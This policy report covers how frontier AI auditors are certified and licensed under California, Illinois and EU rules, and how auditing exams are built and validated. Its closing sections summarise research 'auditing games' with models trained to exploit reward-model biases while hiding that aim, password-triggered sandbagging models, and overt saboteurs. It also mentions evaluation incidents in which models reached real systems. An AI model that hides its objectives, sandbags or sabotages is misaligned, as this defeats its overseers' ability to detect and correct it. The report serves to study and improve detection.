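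The agency must also, as far as practicable, align its criteria with existing audit standards and accept audits prepared for substantially similar requirements. Mondaq cites two examples, audits under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, and SOC 2 reports on a company's controls, which are common in cybersecurity, but notes that acceptance would not be automatic. These audits suit established assurance firms. They provide good evidence about policies and controls, but an auditor can do them well without knowing how to elicit a model's most dangerous abilities.

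SB 813 better equips the agency to remove a weak IVO than to recognise a good one. In its suspension and termination procedures, the agency must consider failures to follow standards, false statements in applications or reports, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that reasonably raises doubts about the organisation's competence. The incidents in which evaluators let models reach real systems might well fall into the last category. An IVO must also send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, its application information and any changes to its governance policies or funding that bear on its independence. The first report is due no sooner than a year after designation.

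SB 813 gives developers a possible legal reason to commission an audit, though it does not require them to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's compliance with a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case but not conclusive. A court that gave this weight would have to consider how good the audit was, and the auditors' competence could become a matter of evidence.

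### The November proposal to license auditors

Newsom's September order also asked the agency to recommend stronger rules, including whether large developers should have to host IVOs on site. The agency prepared its recommendations with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The recommendations would require companies to undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

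This would change what IVOs do. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency, says that licensed IVOs would turn the state's safety standards into testing procedures, assess models continuously, and give regulators unredacted findings. Designing a valid test is harder than running someone else's, and two IVOs could turn the same standard into tests of very different quality, so the state would need people who could judge the tests.

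Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California would be able to revoke the licence of an IVO that failed to maintain enough technical expertise. A small organisation can lose that expertise quickly. If a handful of people left METR for better-paid jobs at AI companies, it would be much less able to investigate a frontier system, even though its name and procedures hadn't changed. A regulator relying on an annual report might not find out for months. It would find out sooner if each licence depended on named people with current certificates in particular kinds of work.

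The panel also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under soft pressure to stay on good terms with the AI labs so that the labs keep working with them. Assignment would relieve some of that pressure, but companies could no longer reject auditors they think are incapable. The state would therefore need its own evidence that the auditors it assigned could do the job.

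California already approves named individuals in at least one other field. The California Air Resources Board's *Executive Order H-24-145* accredits (in this report's terms, certifies) one person as a lead verifier of greenhouse gas emissions reports, under a programme that requires independent verification. This shows that the state can run a scheme for individuals alongside rules for companies. The comparison is imperfect, because an emissions verifier works from detailed regulations on what to report, while an AI auditor often has to decide what to measure.

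The recommendations are not binding. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous systems, but his promise, as Jefferson Public Radio quotes it, does not mention licensing. Some coauthors hope that credentialing auditors for catastrophic risks would later make it easier to test models for other harms, such as discrimination. If it does, the first credentialing criteria could influence a much larger profession than the one that now tests frontier models.

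### Illinois requires the audit

Unlike California, Illinois compels the largest developers to undergo audits but regulates the auditors lightly. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer. Large frontier developers are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

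The auditor must evaluate whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assess the developer's internal controls and governance, and identify any material deviations. This work is closer to a compliance audit than to METR's experiments on models, but doing it well requires some technical knowledge. For example, the law requires developers to assess the risk that models used inside the company will get around human oversight. An auditor who does not know how models behave when tested could confirm that this assessment exists but could not judge its quality.

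Cooley describes the requirement for auditors as "appropriate expertise", while National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it more strictly as demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety. In both descriptions, the developer hires the auditor and is the first to judge whether the auditor's expertise is adequate. Neither account mentions an examination or a list of approved auditors.

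The developer has some reason to choose a good auditor. It must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Penalties under the law reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But these sums are small for a company with revenue of over $500 million, and a lenient auditor may be less likely to uncover a violation. The strength of this incentive therefore depends heavily on whether Illinois officials can recognise a poor report.

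Auditors must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, according to Cooley. Financial auditing has an established body of such standards, but auditing frontier developers does not, so the first auditors will have considerable freedom to decide what good practice is. Their reports could become the model for later ones, even if they are poor.

California and Illinois each have only part of a system for overseeing AI auditors. A firm that audits a developer's compliance with Illinois law might not need to join the California registry, because AB 1405 appears to cover only compliance with California's own laws. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits, but none has become law, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

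### What Europe requires

The European Union's AI Act creates a formal role for outside assessors, though mostly for systems other than frontier models. An organisation called a notified body must assess certain high-risk AI systems before they can go on the market. For many other high-risk systems, the company that makes the system does the assessment itself. National authorities designate notified bodies after reviewing their independence, procedures and staff. A notified body must have enough people with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI system, data and computing, but the Act does not set an examination for its employees.

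General-purpose models have separate obligations, and developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. For models that could pose systemic risks, the code calls for evaluations by both the developer's own staff and adequately qualified independent outsiders. Developers can forgo the outside evaluation in some cases, for example if the model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed or if an early search finds nobody suitable. A shortage of qualified evaluators can therefore lead to fewer outside evaluations.

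The Code is unusually specific about what makes an evaluation team qualified. Its examples include a doctorate or recognised publications relevant to the risk, experience of designing a widely used evaluation method for it, and three years of applied work in a directly relevant field. These criteria are quick to check and leave room for people without a degree. But they measure qualifications, which don't guarantee skill at evaluating models. A virologist with a doctorate may know exactly which laboratory step is dangerous and still prompt the model too poorly to draw out the information it can give about that step. Having designed a respected evaluation is much better evidence of skill, but very few people have done it.

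### Accrediting firms in place of people

Companies that want a recognised certificate for how they manage AI usually have a certification body audit them against ISO/IEC 42001. Since 2025, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has added AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. Some of these requirements cover the competence of the people who plan audits, carry them out and decide on certificates.

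Individual auditors still have to prove their competence only to their employer. This has advantages over a one-off examination, because the employer can watch how an auditor conducts interviews and responds to evasive answers. But the employer also has a commercial reason to find its own staff competent, and an accreditation body that samples files and observes a few audits will not see most of their work.

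The bigger limitation is that ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, such as its AI policy, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. A company could meet the standard and still have a model that cheats on tests or can break into computer systems. An auditor who is good at this work has proved some of the skills needed for a frontier audit, mainly those involving records, interviews and governance.

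In its 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, the UK government considered certifying or registering professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. It favoured starting with professionals. That is reasonable while the technical standards are immature, because an accreditation body cannot easily inspect a firm against a standard that nobody has written. Someone must still decide what a professional should know, and the BCS consortium is writing a competency framework to define this. Until that work is finished, the UK has no certificate to award under the plan.

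### Examinations for individuals

People can already earn credentials in AI auditing. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage information systems, launched its Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) certification in 2025. The certification body PECB certifies lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001. The table gives both bodies' 2025 terms.

| | ISACA AAIA | PECB ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor |
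|---|---|---|
| Required beforehand | A recognised audit credential, such as ISACA's own CISA | No earlier audit credential |
| Format | 90 multiple-choice questions | 80 multiple-choice questions |
| Length | 2.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Pass mark | 450 on a scale from 200 to 800 | 70% |
| Experience | Whatever the earlier credential required | Five years of work, two of them in AI management, and 300 hours of audit activity for the full title |
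| Work on a live model | None | None |

The two bodies examine people at different points in their careers. An AAIA candidate already has a credential such as CISA (Certified Information Systems Auditor), which normally requires five years of relevant work, although education can replace some of it. Candidates are therefore experienced auditors but may be new to AI. PECB lets people take the examination first and gives those who pass without experience the title of provisional auditor. They can apply for higher titles as they gain experience. Clients need to check the exact title on a PECB certificate, because two people who passed the same examination may have very different amounts of experience.

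Neither experience rule requires work on a frontier system. Someone could meet ISACA's by auditing a bank's databases, and PECB's by auditing the management systems of companies that only use other companies' models. Requiring frontier experience would be hard at present, since so few people have had the chance to get it.

The AAIA syllabus gives about a third of its weight to AI governance and risk, nearly half to AI operations, and about a fifth to auditing tools and techniques. It covers many things a frontier auditor needs to know, such as how companies manage data, incidents and changes to models, and how an auditor plans work and collects evidence. The PECB syllabus covers the principles and requirements of the standard, then how to prepare, conduct and close a management-system audit. Either would be useful to a machine-learning researcher who has never interviewed a client's staff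 or traced a claim back to a record.

Both credentials are much weaker on experimental work, such as elicitation, containment, checking whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested, and supervising AI tools. A person could earn either one without having done any of this.

More exam questions on these subjects would only partly solve the problem. If a multiple-choice question had asked what an evaluator should do before giving a model a hacking exercise, the staff of Anthropic and Irregular would surely have chosen to confirm that the environment has no internet connection. Their mistake was to believe that the connection was already closed. To find out whether a candidate would check, an examiner would have to give the candidate an environment with an open connection and watch.

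Neither the California laws nor the European rules require a person to pass a practical test on a frontier model. Clients reading the new registry should know that a firm could truthfully list a lead auditor certified by PECB and an accountant with an AAIA without employing anyone who has tested a frontier model.

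## How is an examination built so that a pass means competence?

Most professions build their examinations in much the same way. Test developers study the job, decide how many marks each part of it deserves, write and try out questions, set a pass mark and score the answers. Later they check whether people who did well in the examination also do good work. Frontier AI auditing does not yet have an examination built this way, and some of the steps would be harder than in medicine or law.

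### Studying the job and dividing up the marks

A job analysis is a systematic study of what practitioners do. For AI auditing, analysts might watch and interview auditors, list their tasks, and then survey a larger group of them about how often each task comes up and how much harm a mistake would do. Checking whether a test environment has an internet connection takes an evaluator little time, but a mistake can let a model into someone else's database, so the task deserves more exam marks than the time it takes would suggest.

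ISO's draft revised standard for certifying people (ISO, 2025) requires certification bodies to carry out a job analysis and keep it up to date. In the analysis, they must identify the tasks, the competence each one needs and any prerequisites, and confirm that the examination matches them. Subject experts must take part in developing the certification scheme, and no single interest may dominate.

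Frontier auditing is hard to analyse as a job because few people do it and much of the work is confidential. A survey also records what auditors do, which may not be what they should do. In early 2026, for example, a survey could easily have left out the task of monitoring a cybersecurity test as it runs, since even the UK AI Security Institute had no monitoring designed for that. The analysts should therefore study accidents as well as ordinary work.

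The job analysis is used to draw up a blueprint, which sets how much of the examination goes to each subject. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme*, for example, gives 19 of the 80 questions in the lead auditor examination to conducting an audit and 7 to closing one. A blueprint for frontier auditors might give 25 of 100 marks to designing tests and eliciting abilities, 20 to containment, 20 to records and interviews, 15 to choosing what to examine, 10 to statistics and 10 to writing conclusions. Machine-learning researchers would probably want more marks for statistics and accountants more for records, which is a good reason to base the weights on a job analysis rather than a committee's preferences.

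### Writing and trying out questions

To test whether candidates understand what a clean result can rule out, an examiner could describe an agent that completed 60 independent runs without trying to leave its test environment. The examiner would then ask how often the agent might still try, at 95% confidence. The right answer is up to about once in 20 runs. The wrong answers should be mistakes that real auditors make, such as "never" or "at most once in 60 runs".

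Examiners then try out the question, often by including it in a live examination without counting it towards the result. They measure its difficulty (the share of candidates who get it right) and its discrimination (how much better strong candidates do on it than weak ones). If 80% of the best third of candidates and 30% of the worst third answer correctly, the discrimination is 0.5, which is very good. If weak candidates do better than strong ones, the answer key may be wrong or out of date.

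AI auditing may at first have too few candidates to judge exam questions reliably from their answers. If 70% of 40 candidates answer a question correctly, that figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. A new scheme would have to rely more on experts reading each question closely, and should treat its first few sittings partly as trials.

### Setting the cut score

The simplest cut score is a fixed percentage. PECB requires 70% for both its lead auditor and lead implementer examinations, although the two exams contain different questions. But with a fixed percentage, the standard changes whenever the questions get harder or easier.

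The Angoff method, named after the psychologist William Angoff, ties the cut score to the questions. A panel of judges first agrees on a description of a barely competent auditor, someone who should pass, but only just. Each judge then estimates what percentage of such people would answer each question correctly. Here are four judges' estimates for a miniature examination in AI auditing:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D | Average |
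|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can 60 clean runs rule out? | 50 | 60 | 45 | 65 | 55 |
| Is this benchmark task possible to solve? | 60 | 70 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| What must an evaluator check before starting a hacking exercise? | 90 | 85 | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| What is wrong with this set of transcripts? | 75 | 80 | 70 | 75 | 75 |
| Does this transcript prove that the model knew it was in a test? | 40 | 55 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
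| **Each judge's cut score** | **63** | **70** | **61** | **66** | **65** |

The cut score is 65%. Judge B alone would have set it at 70% and Judge C at 61%. With only four judges, the average has a standard error of about two percentage points. Panels usually discuss their biggest disagreements, look at how trial candidates did, and estimate again. This panel would probably start with the last question.

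The arithmetic is easy, but judges may struggle to picture a barely competent auditor. Senior doctors have taught many trainees and know what a weak but acceptable one looks like. Judges from a small group of elite evaluators might picture their most junior colleague, who could be excellent by anyone else's standards. The panel should therefore include people who have supervised newcomers, and preferably some who have had to rely on audits.

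Policy also affects cut scores. Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023) gives the cut scores for the multiple-choice test that many American states use in their bar examinations: 133 in New York, 138 in Nevada and 139 in California, which required 144 until 2020. A score of 135 would therefore meet New York's standard but not Nevada's. The article, written by a law school dean and the chair of Nevada's bar examiners, attributes the differences partly to political concerns.

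### Scoring the answers

A machine can mark multiple-choice answers, but a written audit plan needs an examiner with a marking guide. The guide might give two marks for asking how the developer chose its transcripts, two for drawing an independent sample, and one for reporting any gap that remains. Two examiners can mark each plan separately, and a third can settle large differences. ISO's draft requires certification bodies to monitor their examiners' judgements and bars anyone who examined or trained a candidate from deciding whether to certify them.

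The examiners also have to decide whether strength in one subject can make up for weakness in another. Under the blueprint above, a candidate who earned 20% of the marks for containment and 80% of the rest would score 68 and pass, even though such a person should not run a hacking exercise. A separate minimum for containment would solve this, but only if that part of the examination is long enough to give a reliable mark.

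### Reliability and validity

ISO's draft defines reliability as the extent to which scores are consistent across times, places, versions of the examination and examiners. Statisticians usually express it as a number from 0 (pure chance) to 1 (perfect consistency). It determines how far a candidate's mark is likely to stray from the mark they would average over many sittings:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of marks × √(1 − reliability)

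If an examination's marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is 3 points at a reliability of 0.91 and 6 points at 0.64. Assuming the errors follow a bell curve, an auditor whose long-run average is 3 points above the cut score would fail about 16% of the time on the more reliable examination and 31% of the time on the less reliable one.

The same draft defines validity as evidence that an assessment measures what it is meant to measure. A reliable test can lack validity. For example, an examination on the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 could rank candidates in almost the same order every time and be a good test of whether they know the standard, but it would provide little evidence of whether they can tell that a model is deliberately doing badly.

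Showing that an examination is valid takes several kinds of evidence. *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries* (Archer, Lynn and colleagues, 2016) uses a framework with five. The builders of an AI auditing examination would need to show that the questions represent the job, that candidates understand them and examiners mark the answers properly, and that the marks are statistically sound and free of bias. They would also need to compare marks with other measures of skill and examine the consequences of using the examination, including whom it wrongly passes and fails.

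### False passes and false fails

Even a good examination will pass some people who are not competent and fail some who are. Suppose 200 people sit an examination, and 120 of them are competent. If it passes 90% of the competent candidates and 20% of the others, there will be 108 correct passes, 12 false fails and 16 false passes. About 13% of the 124 people who receive a certificate will not be competent.

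Moving the cut score reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. If marks in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the results would be roughly as follows:

| Cut score | Competent people who pass | False passes | False fails | Share of certificate holders who are not competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 114 | 25 | 6 | 18% |
| Original | 108 | 16 | 12 | 13% |
| Higher | 90 | 6 | 30 | 6% |

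The best cut score depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Raising the score prevents 10 false passes but causes 18 more false fails, so it is worthwhile if a false pass does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a false fail. Lowering it prevents 6 false fails but causes 9 more false passes, so it is worthwhile only if a false pass does less than two-thirds as much harm as a false fail.

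A lead auditor who wrongly passes could reassure the public about a dangerous model, which is a reason to use the higher cut score. Someone who will only read transcripts under supervision can do much less damage, so the lower cut score might be better for that role, especially when auditors are scarce. One examination could serve both roles with two cut scores.

The share of certificate holders who are competent depends on the pool of candidates as well as the cut score. If a rush of newcomers meant that only 60 of the 200 candidates were competent, 54 competent candidates and 28 incompetent ones would pass the original examination, so about a third of certificate holders would be incompetent.

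Retakes also weaken the certificate. If everyone who failed could retake the exam twice, nobody learned anything between attempts, and luck on one attempt didn't affect the next, nearly all the competent candidates in the original group of 200 would eventually pass. But so would 49% of the incompetent ones, and about a quarter of certificate holders would not be competent. Real candidates learn between attempts, and the same people tend to struggle each time, so the true effect should be smaller, but it is still a reason to limit retakes or require further training between them.

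Examiners cannot calculate any of these rates from marks alone, because they do not know which candidates are competent. They need other evidence, ideally from the candidates' later work.

### Whether examinations predict later work

Medicine has the best evidence on whether exam scores predict performance in practice. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz et al., 2007) followed 3,424 doctors who took Canada's clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, 17.1% had received at least one complaint that the regulator judged valid. Doctors who scored in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 such complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 for those in the top quarter.

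The researchers also compared the parts of the clinical and written examinations, after adjusting for the doctors' sex, specialty, country of training and province. The last column shows the change in complaint rate for a mark two standard deviations lower.

| Part of the examinations | Reliability | Change in complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.91 | 25% more |
| Written questions on clinical decisions | 0.64 | 51% more |
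| Communication with patients | 0.41 | 38% more |
| Taking a history and examining the patient | 0.66 | No clear change |
| Solving clinical problems | 0.54 | No clear change |

Multiple choice was by far the most reliable part of the exam, but it predicted complaints less strongly than two of the less reliable parts. The margins of error overlap, however. The questions on clinical decisions covered only the steps in a case where doctors tend to make mistakes that affect the patient. Examiners of AI auditors could do the same by asking what a candidate would do when a developer offers transcripts it has selected, and by skipping the parts of an audit that almost everyone gets right.

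The marks explained fewer than half of the complaints. After the researchers adjusted for scores on clinical decisions, being in the bottom quarter for communication explained only another 9.2% of complaints.

Some studies test whether examination scores predict patient deaths, a more serious outcome than complaints. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, studied 455,120 hospital stays under 6,898 newly trained American doctors. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter on the certification examination had a 7-day death rate 8% lower than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. About 3.5% of all patients died within a week, so the difference is roughly three deaths per thousand stays. Ratings from the doctors' training programmes predicted none of the outcomes in the study.

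Those ratings may still pick up things an examination misses. Han, Hamstra and colleagues (2023), in *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, found that among 9,340 doctors, those with low ratings for professionalism and communication were more likely to receive complaints in their first year after training. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links poor results in two British postgraduate examinations to later sanctions.

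*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' scores on the US medical licensing examination with the records of 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score was associated with 6% lower odds that a patient would die in hospital, with a margin of error from 1% to 11%. Differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in patients' likelihood of dying, and differences between hospitals for about 12%. Holding a specialist certificate made no significant difference once the researchers allowed for scores and other characteristics. The study came from within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the examination and has an interest in showing that it works.

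Other results for the same examination are weaker. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* cites one study that found no correlation between scores on the first part of the examination and ratings in the first year of internal medicine training. It also cites a review that found minimal correlation between those scores and several other assessments of trainees.

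The evidence from law is less encouraging. Nevada's bar examiners and their partners compared bar scores with ratings of new lawyers by supervisors, colleagues and judges. Of the 1,414 eligible lawyers, 37% took part. Lawyers who scored one standard deviation higher were rated about 4% higher by judges, 2% higher by supervisors and no higher by colleagues. Nevada Lawyer calls the relationship for the multiple-choice part positive but negligible. The part in which candidates carry out a lawyer's task on paper predicted ratings little better, so resembling the job is not enough to make an examination a good predictor.

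However, the lawyers in Nevada nominated their own raters, which may have hidden some poor work. Anderson and Muller (2019) found that discipline in California was more common among lawyers with low bar scores, but they do not infer that low scores cause misconduct. Discipline is also a crude measure, since only about one in 400 American lawyers was disciplined in 2019.

These studies probably underestimate how useful examinations are, because people who never pass rarely get to practise, and researchers cannot see how badly they would have done. The Canadian study is a small exception, because 52 of its doctors never passed the clinical examination but received licences while the rules were changing.

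A column in The Bar Examiner, a magazine for the people who run bar examinations, offers a more basic objection to judging licensing examinations by these studies. It argues that the examination is meant to identify who is competent at the time, not to predict future performance. This fairly describes what examiners can promise, but clients and regulators want a certificate as evidence of how well the person will do future work. If marks had no connection with that work, it would be hard to justify excluding people who fail.

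Archer and colleagues reviewed the research on licensing examinations for health professionals. Of the 73 papers they examined in full, 24 had evidence on validity. They found correlations between examination performance and some patient outcomes and complaint rates, but no evidence that introducing an examination had caused improvement. High scorers may be more diligent people who would have been better doctors anyway. This is a bigger problem if an examination is meant to improve existing auditors than if it is meant to select good ones.

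The medical studies suggest that results on a well-built examination have a real but modest link to performance at work. The owners of an AI auditing scheme should not expect a stronger link, because the field's knowledge is less settled and auditors' mistakes are harder to count. If 200 certified auditors worked for five years and drew complaints at the Canadian doctors' rate, they would draw about 31 in all, too few to show which parts of the examination are useful. Many bad audits would also never lead to a complaint. The scheme's owners would need other evidence, such as reviews of audit files by experts who do not know the auditors' examination marks.

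### What different formats can measure

An examination's format limits what it can measure, and the formats closest to real audit work are usually the most expensive.

| Format | What it could measure in an AI auditor | What it would miss | Cost and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Knowledge of statistics, standards and methods | Whether the auditor would act on that knowledge unprompted | Hard to write well but cheap to run; very consistent |
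| Written case | Planning an audit, weighing evidence, limiting a conclusion | Live work with models and people | Needs expert markers; fairly consistent with a good guide |
| Oral examination | Reasoning under questioning, handling evasive answers | Slow technical work | Takes examiners' time for every candidate; marks can depend on the examiner |
| Work portfolio | Real audits over months or years | Which parts the candidate did alone | Clients must agree to release material; hard to compare candidates |
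| Performance test | Elicitation, containment, tracing claims through records | Work that takes months, such as judging a company's governance | Expensive to build; needs many tasks for a consistent mark |

Multiple-choice tests are reliable largely because they fit many questions into a few hours. A performance test has time for only a few tasks, and a candidate may be lucky with them. The Canadian clinical examination assessed communication in only three or four of its cases, and Tamblyn and colleagues thought a fair pass-or-fail decision would need about 10 to 14 cases. Under the standard Spearman–Brown formula, if a test with reliability *r* becomes *k* times as long, its reliability becomes *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Making the communication part three and a half times as long would therefore raise its reliability from 0.41 to about 0.71.

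An AI auditing examination with one long containment exercise could favor a candidate who happens to know the cloud service it uses. Ten short exercises would be fairer, but they could not test whether someone stays alert on the third day of an audit.

The United States tried a large performance test for doctors and gave it up. From 2004, its medical graduates had to examine actors playing patients while examiners assessed the graduates' clinical and communication skills. Tamblyn and colleagues noted early complaints about the cost and the lack of evidence that one day's assessment could predict later practice. By the end, candidates paid about $1,300 and travelled to one of five cities, and nearly all American graduates passed. The organisers suspended the examination during the pandemic in 2020 and ended it in 2021.

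A performance test can measure something important and still be poor value if it fails very few people who would otherwise have passed. Such a test could be better value in AI auditing than in medicine, because candidates could do most of the work on a computer without travelling or meeting actors, and because the current workforce is so mixed that many of them might fail. But someone would have to keep rebuilding the exercises as models changed, which the medical tests did not require.

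Portfolios are another way to assess real work. Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman argue in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing* that a two-day written bar examination cannot test whether someone can counsel a client, investigate facts or negotiate. They also say it favours people who can afford preparation courses and eight to ten weeks of full-time study. Oregon's small programme lets some law graduates show their competence through supervised work instead. An AI auditor's portfolio would be harder to assemble, because developers can insist on redactions and several people usually write each report.

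A sensible examination would probably use multiple-choice questions to test breadth of knowledge, a written case to test judgement, and short practical exercises to test containment and elicitation. An oral examination might be worth the expense for lead auditors, who have to question a company's staff and defend unwelcome findings.

### Examinations when candidates have AI

AI models have been passing written professional examinations since 2023, when GPT-4 passed a simulated American bar examination. A pass in an unsupervised written test is therefore no longer good evidence that the candidate did the work.

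A model that passes the examination may not be a competent auditor. A person who can answer 90 questions about auditing has usually spent years studying or doing it, and has picked up other skills on the way. Examiners can infer much less about a model from the same mark. The AI agents that METR used at OpenAI, for example, sometimes got the records wrong.

Auditors use AI at work, so an examination that bans it throughout would test a job that few of them do. But someone who cannot interpret 60 clean runs without help may not notice when an AI tool misinterprets them. The best design is probably a short supervised paper without AI and a longer practical with it. In the practical, examiners could supply an AI-written summary that contains a serious mistake and see whether the candidate checks it against the records.

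Everyone taking the practical should have the same model, tools and usage limit. Otherwise scores would partly reflect who could afford the best subscription. The examiners would also have to review the cut score whenever they changed the model, because the Angoff judges would have estimated how a barely competent auditor performs with the old one.

ISO's draft does not rule out this arrangement. It requires certification bodies to keep "unauthorized aids" out of the examination, which implies that a scheme may authorise some. Bodies must also confirm each candidate's identity, monitor results for signs of cheating, and supervise candidates in real time unless they can show they meet the other security requirements without it. Supervision may be remote, and an autonomous system may carry it out. PJLA (2026), an accreditation body, confirms that the revision expands the definition of supervision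 to cover remote and online examinations.

A test centre looks safer than webcam supervision for the exam paper that candidates must complete without AI. Candidates for this certificate are likely to be unusually good at getting a model to help them unnoticed, and they would need only a second device outside the camera's view.

ISO/IEC lists new requirements on AI among the main changes in the final standard. They cover the certification body's own use of AI, for example to write questions, mark answers or watch candidates. The 2025 draft required the body to monitor the AI, have subject experts validate its results, provide human oversight, and demonstrate that its use was valid, reliable and fair. The body also had to publish how far it used AI in certification and tell people when they were dealing with an AI.

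The revision of ISO/IEC 17024 sets out what certification bodies must achieve and leaves them to work out how, according to ANSI's *How NIST AI Framework Can be Used for ISO/IEC 17024 Compliance*, which was written before the final version came out. At a webinar described in ANAB's *AI and the Revised ISO/IEC 17024*, people from the industry were still asking how to document human oversight and whether they could use commercial AI tools whose training they did not control.

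A certification body for AI auditors could test an AI marker by having experts mark the same few hundred answers without seeing its marks. The body would need to check agreement near the cut score as well as on average, because a marker that rewards fluent writing might be wrong mainly about candidates near the cut score. It would also have to choose its supplier carefully, because candidates could reasonably question the impartiality of an OpenAI model marking answers about auditing OpenAI. If the body used such a model, the draft would require it to document how it managed that risk.

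## Can auditors be tested on models with planted faults?

The most direct way to test whether someone can audit a model is to give them one with a defect the examiner planted and see whether they find it. Researchers call this an auditing game. They have mostly used it to compare methods and tools, but it also gives examiners a known right answer, which is rare in AI auditing.

### The blind audit of 2025

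Marks and colleagues described the best-known game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with the hidden aim of doing whatever it expected a reward model to score highly. A reward model is a program that grades a model's answers during training, and its grades contain errors that the model can learn to exploit.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, using the same three stages of training. First, the model learned from invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for film recommendations or needless decimal places. Next, the researchers trained it to act on all but five of these biases. They held back the five to test whether it would also exploit biases it knew only from the documents,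 which would suggest it had learned a general aim rather than a list of habits. Finally, they trained it to conceal the aim when questioned.

Four teams that knew nothing about this training then had three days to find the single motive behind the model's odd habits. Three teams could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the motive. Their methods included searching the data, trying unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the motive.

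### Skill or access?

This result is better evidence about access than about skill. The three teams with full access all won, so the game did not rank them, and the losing team had much less access. The outcome might have been different if the losing team had had the training data or the winners had not.

AI agents can help separate the effect of an auditor's skill from that of its tools, because researchers can run the same agent many times with different tools and attribute differences in its success rate to the tools. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text. An agent with this tool found the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts, without access to the training data. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when it had other tools for studying the model's internal workings.

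But auditors with good access can still fail. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were clean but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It identified one of the sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly classified all three clean models as sandbagging.

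The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the clean models too, so a higher score was not proof of sandbagging.

Faults are much easier to find when models have not been trained to hide them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to conceal it, and added two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit setting. Sam Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the five models and got all of them right. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the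 three saboteurs. Bowman found the evidence against the other two, which was lost in the averages, by reading the individual transcripts with the most worrying scores. This is the clearest sign of individual skill in any of these games, though it comes from one experienced person playing once.

An examiner should give every candidate the same access to the model and state the level of access on the certificate. Someone who passed with full access to a model's weights has not shown that they can audit a model through its ordinary interface.

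### Twenty-five auditors and 104 audits

A larger experiment used research records instead of models. For *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) compiled 22 complete records of AI safety experiments. In 12 of them, the researcher had deliberately steered the work to a wrong conclusion. Twenty-five auditors with varying experience carried out 104 audits, each with 90 minutes of active work. They could use AI tools and rerun experiments, and they knew that about half the records were faulty.

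Auditors rated sabotage at least 50% likely in 30 of the 55 audits of sabotaged records (55%) and in 17 of the 49 audits of clean ones (35%). If you picked one audit of each kind at random, the sabotaged record would have received the higher probability about 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, which is well within the margin of error of that figure. Auditors had 155 chances to identify a particular planted fault and fully identified it in 27 (17%).

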